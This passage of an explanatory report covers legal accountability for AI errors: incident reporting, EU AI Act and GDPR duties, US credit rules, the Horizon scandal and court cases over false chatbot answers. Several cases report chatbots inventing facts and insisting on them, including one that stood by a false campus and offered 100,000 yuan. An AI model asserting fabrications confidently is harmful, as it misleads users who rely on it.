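Debes told Help Net Security that most teams don't investigate this far. They log the error, perhaps add it to a test set, and move on, because the model works well 98 percent of the time and they are under pressure to deliver new features. This is one practitioner's impression, unsupported by a survey. It is plausible because trained annotators needed almost half an hour per failure just to identify where it began. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) also lists late detection of incidents and inadequate documentation of deployed systems among the problems its participants discussed.

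Shared databases could let one organisation learn from another's errors. The best-known is the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on media reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed 962 of its incidents and 4,743 related reports. The paper accepts that the database has fallen short of its original aim of technical learning, but found it useful for studying how developers, deployers, victims and lawmakers respond to failures. The refund bot's error involved a single sofa, so it might never make the news. If it did, an entry might record what the bot promised, who complained and whether the shop apologised, but probably not the retrieved page, the system prompt or the model version, since journalists rarely have access to them.

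Companies have this information but little reason to publish it. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the database, looks back on eight years of work on it. He hoped companies and governments would contribute their own incident data, as airlines do, but they have not done so on the scale he wanted. He thinks they hold back because an honest account of what went wrong and why is what a claimant's lawyer would ask for in court. Many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as a harm.

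Governments could collect the data, but McGregor thinks powerful companies would resist a register that increased their liability. He suggests governments start with security incidents, where reporting is already well established. Existing legal duties to report AI incidents cover only the most serious cases. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page describes work on shared definitions and a common reporting framework, which would make reports from different countries easier to compare. But a standard form would not help an investigator much if the organisation filling it in had not kept the prompt and the retrieved documents.

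McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's legal exposure. The furniture shop could fix its bot this way, but another shop using the same software might not hear about the fault until its own customers complain.

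## What records and explanations does the law require?

Companies have little reason to publish an honest account of an AI error, and some keep too few records to write one. Legislators have therefore required some companies to keep records that the authorities can inspect, or to explain decisions to the people affected. Most of these duties depend on what the system does, so a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants has many of them, while a company that offers a general chatbot has very few.

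### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's most detailed rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as credit scoring, hiring and exam marking, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Neither annex covers the furniture shop's refund bot.

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 15 | Provider | State the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
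| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Same |
| 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months | Same |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain a decision to the person affected | 2 August 2026 |

The instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that lower the accuracy, which for a hospital system could include a new kind of scanner. But neither article mentions calibration, and an accuracy figure is little guide to confident errors. In the earlier example with 10,000 answers, two of the systems were equally accurate, but reviewers missed far more errors from one of them. Article 13 requires information that helps deployers interpret the output, so a provider whose system displays "98 percent" arguably has to explain what that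 number means.

Article 12 requires logs mainly for spotting risks and monitoring the system in use. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where the log must include the time of each use and the input that led to a match. Other providers must decide for themselves whether to record the model version, the system prompt or the retrieved documents. Six months can also be too short. If a job applicant rejected in January learns in September that software made the decision, the employer may already have deleted the log. Other laws can require a longer period, and data protection law can require a shorter one.

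Article 73 covers only serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or the breach is widespread. The provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause before it informs the authorities. The refund bot's investigator followed the same principle when she copied the logs before the shop corrected its help page.

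### What the 2026 delay covers

The start dates in the table come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). It postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III (Articles 6 to 27), which include the duties on accuracy information and logs, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay doesn't cover Articles 73 and 86, which are in Chapter IX, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still applies to them.

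Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. According to RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the right applies only when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

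It is doubtful whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as "high-risk", is one of the postponed articles, so a bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. A rejected applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, and that legislators would have said so if they had wanted to postpone the right.

The bank has a better argument in Article 111(2). Under the amended text, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the start date only if the design changes significantly on or after that date. The credit-scoring systems in use in October 2026 were all on the market before the December 2027 start date, so on a literal reading their operators don't owe an explanation under Article 86 either. The exemption also covers new copies of an old product. If a provider lawfully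 sold one unit before the start date, a bank could install another unit of the same model in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design was unchanged. Much will depend on whether retraining a model counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

Even after Article 86 takes full effect, it will apply only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, an academic research programme, expects it to have limited practical effect alongside the older right in data protection law. It could still help when an official makes the final decision with advice from an AI system, which the older right may not cover. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must allow people to challenge decisions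 effectively.

### The EU right to know the logic behind a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force across the EU since 2018, already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. When a company makes such a decision, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) established who must give this information and what it must contain.

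In *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21, December 2023), a bank had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked the agency to give her information about her data and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* highlights that phrase. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank didn't know how the score was produced and the agency could say it had made no decision.

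The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 2025) concerns what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When CK asked why, Dun & Bradstreet said that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that she was entitled to more information, but Dun & Bradstreet provided none, and the City of Vienna refused to enforce the judgment.

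A court in Vienna then asked the CJEU what information CK should receive. The Vienna court's expert had proposed giving her the personal data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding twelve months, so she could check this information.

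The CJEU required a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". CK must be able to see which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, and complicated calculations don't excuse a company from explaining them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. A bank could write, for example, "Without the unpaid debt recorded on 3 March, we would have approved your application." If the debt belongs to someone else, the applicant can see the error at once. Shapley values don't identify what would have changed the outcome, as the fraud example showed.

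"Actually applied" in effect requires explanations to be faithful. Dun & Bradstreet's explanation was easy to understand but didn't fit its decision, and the court said the company would have to explain the difference. An ordinary applicant can't verify that an explanation is faithful, but she can complain to the data protection authority, which can demand the information it needs from the company.

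Trade secrets don't automatically override the right. A company that considers the information secret has to give it to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The formula itself may be withheld. The CJEU therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

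For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a clerk, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. For consumer credit, the lender must also keep the application and the information used to evaluate it for 25 months, about four times the AI Act's minimum for logs.

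The official commentary on Regulation B describes how a lender can find the principal reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who barely passed, and reports the factors where the applicant fell furthest short. If an applicant got 22 points for payment history against an average of 40, and 18 for employment against an average of 20, payment history is the main reason. This works well for a scorecard that adds up points. In a neural network, the effect of one factor can depend on all the others, so the lender needs an attribution method such as SHAP, with the weaknesses described earlier.

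In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't give specific reasons for denying credit. The bureau can withdraw such guidance, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B.

The notice can still lack detail. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short or how many more years would have changed the decision. But if the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets the applicant find out which agency supplied the report, get a free copy and dispute mistakes. The agency generally has to investigate a dispute within 30 days.

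Some states want similar explanations for other automated decisions. California's privacy regulations give people access to the logic behind significant decisions in areas such as jobs and housing if technology replaces or largely replaces human judgement. Businesses must comply from January 2027, but they may withhold trade secrets, and much of the data that lenders hold is exempt from the state's privacy law. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, went further and required companies to state the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision and give people a chance to correct the data and appeal. In August 2025 the state postponed the law from February to June 2026 to give legislators another session to revise it, so the original wording may not reflect what companies must do today. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but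 the order does not itself repeal any of them.

### When courts presume that the computer was right

The British Post Office scandal shows what can happen when people can't get a computer's records. Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, contained no AI. It showed shortfalls at local branches where no money was missing, and the Post Office prosecuted the subpostmasters who ran them. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), there were reportedly more than 900 convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the 11 years before.

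Prosecutors had an important legal advantage. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer's output to show that it had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts in England and Wales have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it may not have been. Only then does the party relying on the output have to prove its reliability.

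A subpostmaster could rarely produce such evidence. She saw a shortfall on her screen, but Fujitsu held the records of known errors. She needed those records to cast doubt on Horizon, but had difficulty getting them without first showing a reason to doubt it. According to a lawyer cited by Computer Weekly, defendants had to explain Horizon's problems to a jury when all they could do was point to the shortfalls. More than 500 subpostmasters eventually obtained Fujitsu's internal error records through a civil case they brought, and in 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts.

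Parliament quashed the convictions through a special Act in May 2024. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid more than £1.7 billion to 14,000 people, as Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal*.

The presumption was one cause, and the Post Office's failure to disclose evidence it should have disclosed was another. A different rule on computers might not have prevented that failure. The old rule, section 69, did not protect everyone either. Narinder Aujla, a subpostmaster in Dudley, went to prison in 1998, while it was still in force, over a £10,000 shortfall in Capture, an earlier accounting program. The CCRC, the commission that reviews possible miscarriages of justice, has referred his case to the Court of Appeal. Section 69 could also be easy to satisfy. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working.

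Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence between January and April 2025. It proposed new rules for material that software generates, including AI output, but not for text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, want the party that relies on software to prove its reliability, with more scrutiny for some types of system. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records a proposal in February 2026 to bring back section 69. When the House of Lords returned to the bill on 10 March, a speaker complained that the "absurdity" of presuming computers reliable would remain, according to Hansard. A minister, Lord Stockwood, has spoken of bringing the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal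 presumption on computer evidence*.

Under the EU's new product liability rules, courts hearing some damages claims presume a product defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

It isn't clear what "working correctly" would mean for an AI system. Its confident errors may be neither immediately obvious nor due to wrong data entry, yet the Law Commission recommended repealing section 69 in 1997 partly because it thought most computer errors were one or the other. A language model that invents a refund rule may be running as its developers designed it, with no bug to find. A court would learn more by asking how often the system gives wrong answers to similar questions, and whether its confidence scores distinguish those answers from right ones.

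### A refused loan and a wrong deadline

Suppose a lender's system gives an applicant a 96 percent chance of defaulting because a credit agency has mixed up her file with the file of another woman with the same name, who owes €8,000. The existing rules work well for exposing this kind of error. In the United States, the notice would mention unpaid debts, and she could get the credit report and dispute the entry. In the EU, she could ask for her data, learn that the debt had changed the decision and demand a correction.

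Suppose instead that her file is accurate. She has had four employers in three years because she works on film productions, and she has always paid her bills. The model treats frequent job changes as a sign of risk and gives her the same 96 percent. An honest explanation would name her employment history, but there would be no false entry to correct. Under the GDPR she could generally contest a fully automated refusal and have a person review it, but US federal law gives her no general right to human review. She would also struggle to prove the score wrong, because nobody can observe whether she would have repaid a loan she never received. To measure such errors, a lender would have to approve some of the applicants its model rejects.

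The tax adviser is worse off if she used a general chatbot to look up the deadline. Looking up tax rules for a client is not a high-risk use under Annex III, so the Act's rules on logs and accuracy information don't apply. Its transparency rules do apply, and Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that they started in August 2026 even though other rules were delayed. They require providers to make clear that users are dealing with an AI system and to mark generated content so that software can detect it. They don't require providers to explain why the chatbot answered "31 January" or to record where the date came from. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models also have to report serious incidents, but a penalty for one late tax return would not qualify.

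The GDPR doesn't entitle her to an explanation of the answer either, because the chatbot made no decision about her or her client. She could probably obtain a copy of her conversation, since it contains her personal data, and that would prove what the chatbot wrote. Only the company would have the system prompt, the model version and any documents the chatbot retrieved, if it had kept them.

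## Whom have courts held responsible for false AI answers?

Someone harmed by a false AI answer often has no right to an explanation of it, but she can still ask a court to award damages or prohibit the false statement. The first cases have had very different results. Air Canada had to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed, and a Munich court ordered Google to stop presenting two publishers as scammers. But the makers of two general chatbots won their cases, one in China and one in the United States. Judges have also fined lawyers who cited court decisions that a chatbot had invented. The main rulings for and against the companies all come from courts or tribunals of first instance, so higher courts may disagree.

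### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's date. Its reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked two one-way flights for C$1,630.36 in total and applied for the reduction within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not refund the difference.

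Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online small-claims tribunal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was inaccurate or misleading, that the airline made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

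Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In his view, the chatbot was just part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to know which part of the site was accurate and should not have to check one part against another. The airline's last defence, which relied on its contract terms, failed because it never submitted them.

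Rivers calculated that the two flights would have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement fare. He awarded the difference between that and the price paid, C$650.88, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada told reporters that it would comply. Business Law Today notes that the ruling is not a court decision and that other judges are free to disagree with it.

Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, although the airline had told him nothing about how its chatbot worked. The cause might have been an outdated document, a failed search or a made-up answer from the model, but it made no difference to the passenger's claim. By the same reasoning, the furniture shop would probably owe the sofa's buyer compensation even if the software firm had forgotten to update the bot's copy of the returns policy. The shop could then try to recover the money from the firm under their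 contract.

### Google's AI Overviews

Google shows AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model, above its ordinary search results. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam) to people who searched for a Munich publisher's online shop. The overview for the suggested search began with "Yes", followed by claims that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, lured customers into subscription traps and often changed its name. It also included a list of typical features of the supposed scam and advice on what to do. The first cited source was a law firm's warning about a different business, and the warning did not mention the publisher.

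The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February. Two weeks later Google asked for more information. The text eventually changed, and a new overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business.

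In a judgment of 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court treated a Google AI overview as Google's own statement (LG München I, 2026). German law distinguishes between someone who makes a harmful statement and someone who merely helps to spread it. A search engine normally belongs to the second group and has to act only after it learns of an obvious violation. The court rejected Google's argument that this rule also covered its overviews.

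The court pointed to the opening "Yes", the overview's own wording and structure, and above all the claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Germany's highest civil court had protected search engines because they cannot check the whole web and the internet would be hard to use without them. The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to the overviews, because Google could compare an overview with the pages it summarised, and people could use the search engine without overviews. The judges also reasoned that the publisher would lack protection if Google were not liable, since it could not sue the linked websites over accusations they had never made.

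At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a reader's ability to disprove a statement does not normally excuse the person who made it. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline, for which a publisher can be liable even if the article corrects the impression. Readers could understand the overview on its own, and it contained no sign that it might be unreliable. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

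Boyd (2026) writes in *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* that Google also relied on the warning "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses". The court did not discuss that wording in its judgment, which leaves open whether a more prominent or more specific warning would help.

Google also argued that the case was moot because the text no longer appeared. The judges rejected this because overviews vary and Google could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the accusations again. The same variability made the refund bot's error harder to investigate, because a rerun gave the correct answer.

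The court prohibited eight statements about the parent company and seven about the subsidiary, but allowed the claim that they worked with a certain debt collector. That claim was not damaging enough to make Google prove it true, and the publishers had not shown it to be false. Google did have to prove the more damaging factual claims. It submitted negative customer reviews, but the court held that anonymous complaints did not establish the facts. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation and must pay 80 percent of the court costs. The publishers had not asked for damages.

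The ruling is an interim injunction, which a German court grants on preliminary evidence, and is not final. *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (Foo, 2026) quotes a Google spokesperson who described the errors as "specific and narrow" and said the company planned to appeal. The Decoder's headline, *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*, suggests that the appeal is under way, but the article reports only the plan.

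### A contrary ruling from Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view of the same product. A perfume company wanted to stop Google's AI features from naming cheap imitations of its fragrances when users asked for them. LG Berlin II (2026) refused the injunction. Under EU trade mark law, the company had to show that Google used the brand names in its own commercial communication and controlled how they were used.

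The court found that a reasonably attentive user sees an AI Overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create its own content. It also found that Google does not control what an overview contains, because the contents depend on what other websites have published. The Munich court, by contrast, had reasoned that only Google could influence the algorithms.

The rulings differ partly because the facts did. The Berlin overviews passed on product comparisons that websites had actually made, whereas the Munich overview connected a publisher to a business it had no link to. The law was different too. The Berlin court did not rule on whether Google was liable as an indirect contributor, although The Decoder summarises the ruling as giving it limited liability on that basis. The perfume company had expressly left aside whether Google had failed to act after a complaint.

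The Munich and Berlin courts still disagree about control. Google designs the system that writes the overviews, but nobody at Google chooses the individual sentences. The Munich judges gave more weight to Google's design of the system, and the Berlin judges to its lack of control over individual answers. An appeal court could reconcile the results by holding Google responsible for what its model adds to the sources and treating faithful summaries like search results. That would require comparing each disputed claim with the linked pages, which is much easier than explaining what happened inside the model.

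According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, a provider is in principle liable for AI output that counts as its own statement, as if it had written the content itself. The Hamburg regional court applied similar reasoning in September 2025, when it issued an injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely claimed on X that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact.

### A chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

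In June 2025, a Chinese user asked a general chatbot about a university for a sibling's application, according to City News Service's *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000. Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*. The chatbot gave inaccurate information about a campus. When he objected, it replied that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It acknowledged the error only after he supplied details from the university's website. It also suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, and he sued there for 9,999 yuan.

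Song and Wu (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, report that the court first held that the promise was not binding. The court reasoned that an AI system is not a legal person and can't make a promise of its own. The promise was not the company's either, because the company had not used the chatbot to announce its intentions or indicated that it would honour whatever the chatbot wrote. The court also thought that social conventions and business practice did not yet make it reasonable to rely on such an offer.

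The user could still have won if the company had wrongfully caused him a loss. The court classified the chatbot as a service and applied China's general negligence rule rather than its rules for defective products, which don't require proof of fault. It reasoned that a general chatbot has no single purpose to test its quality against, that its text is not usually highly dangerous, and that the company can't sufficiently foresee or control each answer. It also worried that strict liability would hold back the industry.

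The company's duties under this rule depend on the type of content. It must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits. It must also prominently warn users that answers may be wrong, and warn them directly at the time when important interests are at stake. Finally, it must use the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in a comment published with the report that the company must succeed in screening out prohibited content, but only has to make a reasonable effort on accuracy.

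The court found that the company had done enough by putting warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window, and by having the chatbot search for documents to support its answers. The court accepted these general warnings, though one could argue that choosing a university is important enough to need a special one. It also found no evidence that the wrong answer had influenced the user's decision or caused him to miss an application or spend money.

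Sixth Tone reported in late January 2026 that the court had dismissed the case in December, while other accounts date the ruling to January. Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final. The user's case was weak because he had noticed the mistake during the conversation. A student who missed a deadline because of a chatbot's answer could prove harm, but would still have to show that the company had been careless.

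### The radio host and the invented embezzlement

Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued OpenAI in 2023 over what ChatGPT had written about him to one journalist, Fred Riehl. Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint that had nothing to do with Walters. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) recounts that ChatGPT falsely stated that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement.

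Judge Tracie Cason rejected the claim on 19 May 2025, without a trial. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. According to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), she noted that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it could be inaccurate. It had also told him at one point that it could not open the link to the complaint, and he had his own copy to check the output against. Within about an hour and a half, Riehl established that the accusation was false, and he never published it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports that Walters also failed to show that Riehl had believed it.

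Cason also found no evidence of negligence. Because Walters was a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. He could not, and he admitted that he had suffered no loss. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, notes that Cason did not accept that a company is automatically liable whenever its model hallucinates. He also reads her as implying that any effort to reduce hallucinations rules out actual malice. That rule would be generous to developers, since all the large ones make some effort.

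A Georgia trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, although OpenAI's own lawyers, Wilson Sonsini (2025), call this one "precedent-setting". They also say the court had earlier refused to dismiss the case. OpenAI therefore had to present evidence about its warnings and precautions before it could win. Another claimant might succeed if readers believed the false answer and the claimant lost business.

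### Other American lawsuits

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 because an AI Overview stated that the state's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar businesses, but not Wolf River. The company claims that customers cancelled contracts after reading the false information, and it wants more than $100 million. By the end of 2025, no court had decided whether Google was liable. If the courts treat Wolf River as a private party, it will have to prove negligence but not actual malice.

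Some disputes have ended without a ruling on who is responsible. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot falsely linked him to the riot at the US Capitol. They settled in August, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in AI. In October he sued Google over similar false claims. Jeffery Battle, a businessman, sued Microsoft in Maryland after Bing confused him with a convicted terrorist who had almost the same name. A judge sent the case to private arbitration in 2024. Settlements and arbitration may compensate the claimant, but they give others little guidance on how a court would treat the same error.

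American law draws a line similar to the one in the Munich case. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for content that someone else provided. To defend a chatbot's answer under Section 230, a company would have to argue that it had no part in creating the answer. OpenAI did not rely on this protection against Walters.

### Lawyers who cite invented cases

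Courts have been much less forgiving towards lawyers. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. His lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and it answered yes. The judge, Kevin Castel, wrote that lawyers may properly use reliable AI tools. He fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000 because they had not checked the decisions and had stood by them after others questioned whether the decisions existed. He also ordered them to notify each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented decision.

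In September 2025, California's Court of Appeal dealt with a similar failure in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, an employment dispute. The employee's lawyer had drafted his briefs, used ChatGPT to improve the writing, and then used other AI tools to check the result for errors. He filed the revised briefs without reading them. Of the 23 quotations from court decisions in the opening brief, 21 were false. Some of the cited decisions did not discuss the topic they were cited for, and a few did not exist.

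The lawyer apologised and said he had not known that ChatGPT could invent quotations. The court fined him $10,000, ordered him to give his client a copy of its opinion and sent one to the state bar. It held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file, whatever its source. Using several AI tools had not replaced that check. The court refused the opposing side's request for legal costs, partly because that side's lawyers had not noticed the false quotations either.

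A lawyer is also responsible for errors in research that someone else gives him, because he has a duty to check it. In June 2025, the High Court in London decided *Al-Haroun*, in which a solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI. Eighteen of the 45 authorities they cited did not exist. The court referred the solicitor to his professional regulator.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By November 2025 it had more than 500 entries, and he was adding two or three a day. Many of the entries involve people who represented themselves, so the total is not a count of sanctioned lawyers. The database contains only errors that someone noticed and a judge mentioned.

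Cases against lawyers who file false AI citations are easier to decide than a claim against a developer. The judge can establish in minutes that the cited decision does not exist, and she knows who signed the brief. She doesn't need proof that anyone lost money, because the lawyer owes the court a duty to check. Trusting a confident answer is therefore seldom an excuse, though it may persuade the judge that the lawyer did not mean to deceive anyone, which can reduce the penalty.

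### Why the outcomes differ

| Case | Was it the company's own statement? | Warnings | Did the claimant have to prove fault? | Harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | Yes, as part of its website | None discussed | Yes, negligence | C$650.88 | Air Canada paid |
| Munich publishers | Yes | Google's argument that users know to check failed | No, for an injunction | Threat to their reputation | Google must stop |
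| Hangzhou user | The promise was not | Helped the company | Yes, negligence | None proven | Claim dismissed |
| Walters | Not the deciding issue | Helped OpenAI | Yes, actual malice | None | Claim dismissed |

The products differed in how easily the company could check their answers. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own fares, which the company could know with certainty. Google's overview summarised a few web pages that Google could have checked it against. The two general chatbots answered open questions on any subject, and the Hangzhou court declined to impose strict liability partly because the company had limited control over such answers. A company that uses AI to describe its own prices, policies or products should therefore expect less sympathy from courts than one that offers a general chatbot.

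Warnings helped the subject of a false answer when the reader heeded them. Riehl did not believe the accusation against Walters, so it did not damage Walters's reputation. The Munich publishers could not make strangers read a warning or open the links, and a potential customer who believed the overview might have shopped elsewhere.

A general warning also cannot help users tell right answers from wrong ones, because it appears beside both. The score of 90.4 percent for everything in the earlier example had the same flaw. A user who takes the warning seriously has to check every answer. The courts have hardly discussed these practical limits. Doubt expressed about a particular answer is more useful, and in the experiment by Kim and colleagues it led people to follow fewer wrong answers. A court could reasonably give such a specific warning more weight than a permanent line at the bottom of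 the screen.

Whether someone relied on the answer mattered for compensation. Moffatt bought tickets because of it, while the Hangzhou user noticed the error before it caused any loss he could show. The publishers in the Munich case didn't have to prove reliance because they wanted to prevent damage to their name. They didn't have to prove fault either, but generally would under German law if they now claimed damages, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google must pay for every false overview.

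### Did confidence or technical explanations matter?

The Munich judges came closest to treating the confident form of an answer as legally relevant. They cited the opening "Yes" as evidence that Google was making its own statement, and they relied on the fact that the answer expressed no doubt when they rejected the argument that users could check it. An overview that began "Some websites complain about a company with a similar name" might have led to a different result, though mainly because it would have been more accurate.

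The chatbot's extremely confident answer made no difference in Hangzhou. The chatbot had backed its claim with an offer of money, but the court still thought it unreasonable to rely on the offer. In the Air Canada case, Rivers asked only why a customer should trust one part of the website less than another, and did not analyse the chatbot's tone. Neither he nor the Munich judges mentioned a confidence score or asked how often the system was wrong when it sounded sure.

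Technical evidence mainly helped companies show that they had been careful. The Hangzhou company could point to its document search and OpenAI to its work on reducing errors. Air Canada offered no technical evidence and lost. Such evidence concerns a company's general precautions and doesn't explain why the model invented the campus or the embezzlement. None of these rulings depended on finding the cause inside the model. The Munich court did the most useful tracing by comparing the overview with its sources, which requires only a browser.

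The client's claim against the tax adviser would most closely resemble the cases against lawyers. The adviser passed on "31 January" in a letter under her own name, and the client saw no warning that the date might be wrong. If professional standards required the adviser to check it, how certain the chatbot had sounded would hardly be a defence. Her own claim against the chatbot's provider would be much harder to win, because she would probably have seen its warnings and, under the approach in Hangzhou, would have to prove that the provider had been careless, using technical records that only the provider holds.

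## What do product liability and insurance cover?

The tax adviser would have to prove that the chatbot's provider had been careless. Product liability law drops that requirement for certain kinds of harm. Under this strict liability, a claimant must prove only that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If a kettle's handle snaps and the water scalds its owner, the manufacturer must pay even if its quality checks were excellent.

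The EU has had a product liability law since 1985, but it was unclear whether it applied to software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles this by listing software among products. According to its recitals, the explanatory notes before the articles, this includes AI systems and applies whether the software runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and AI providers count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it commercially.

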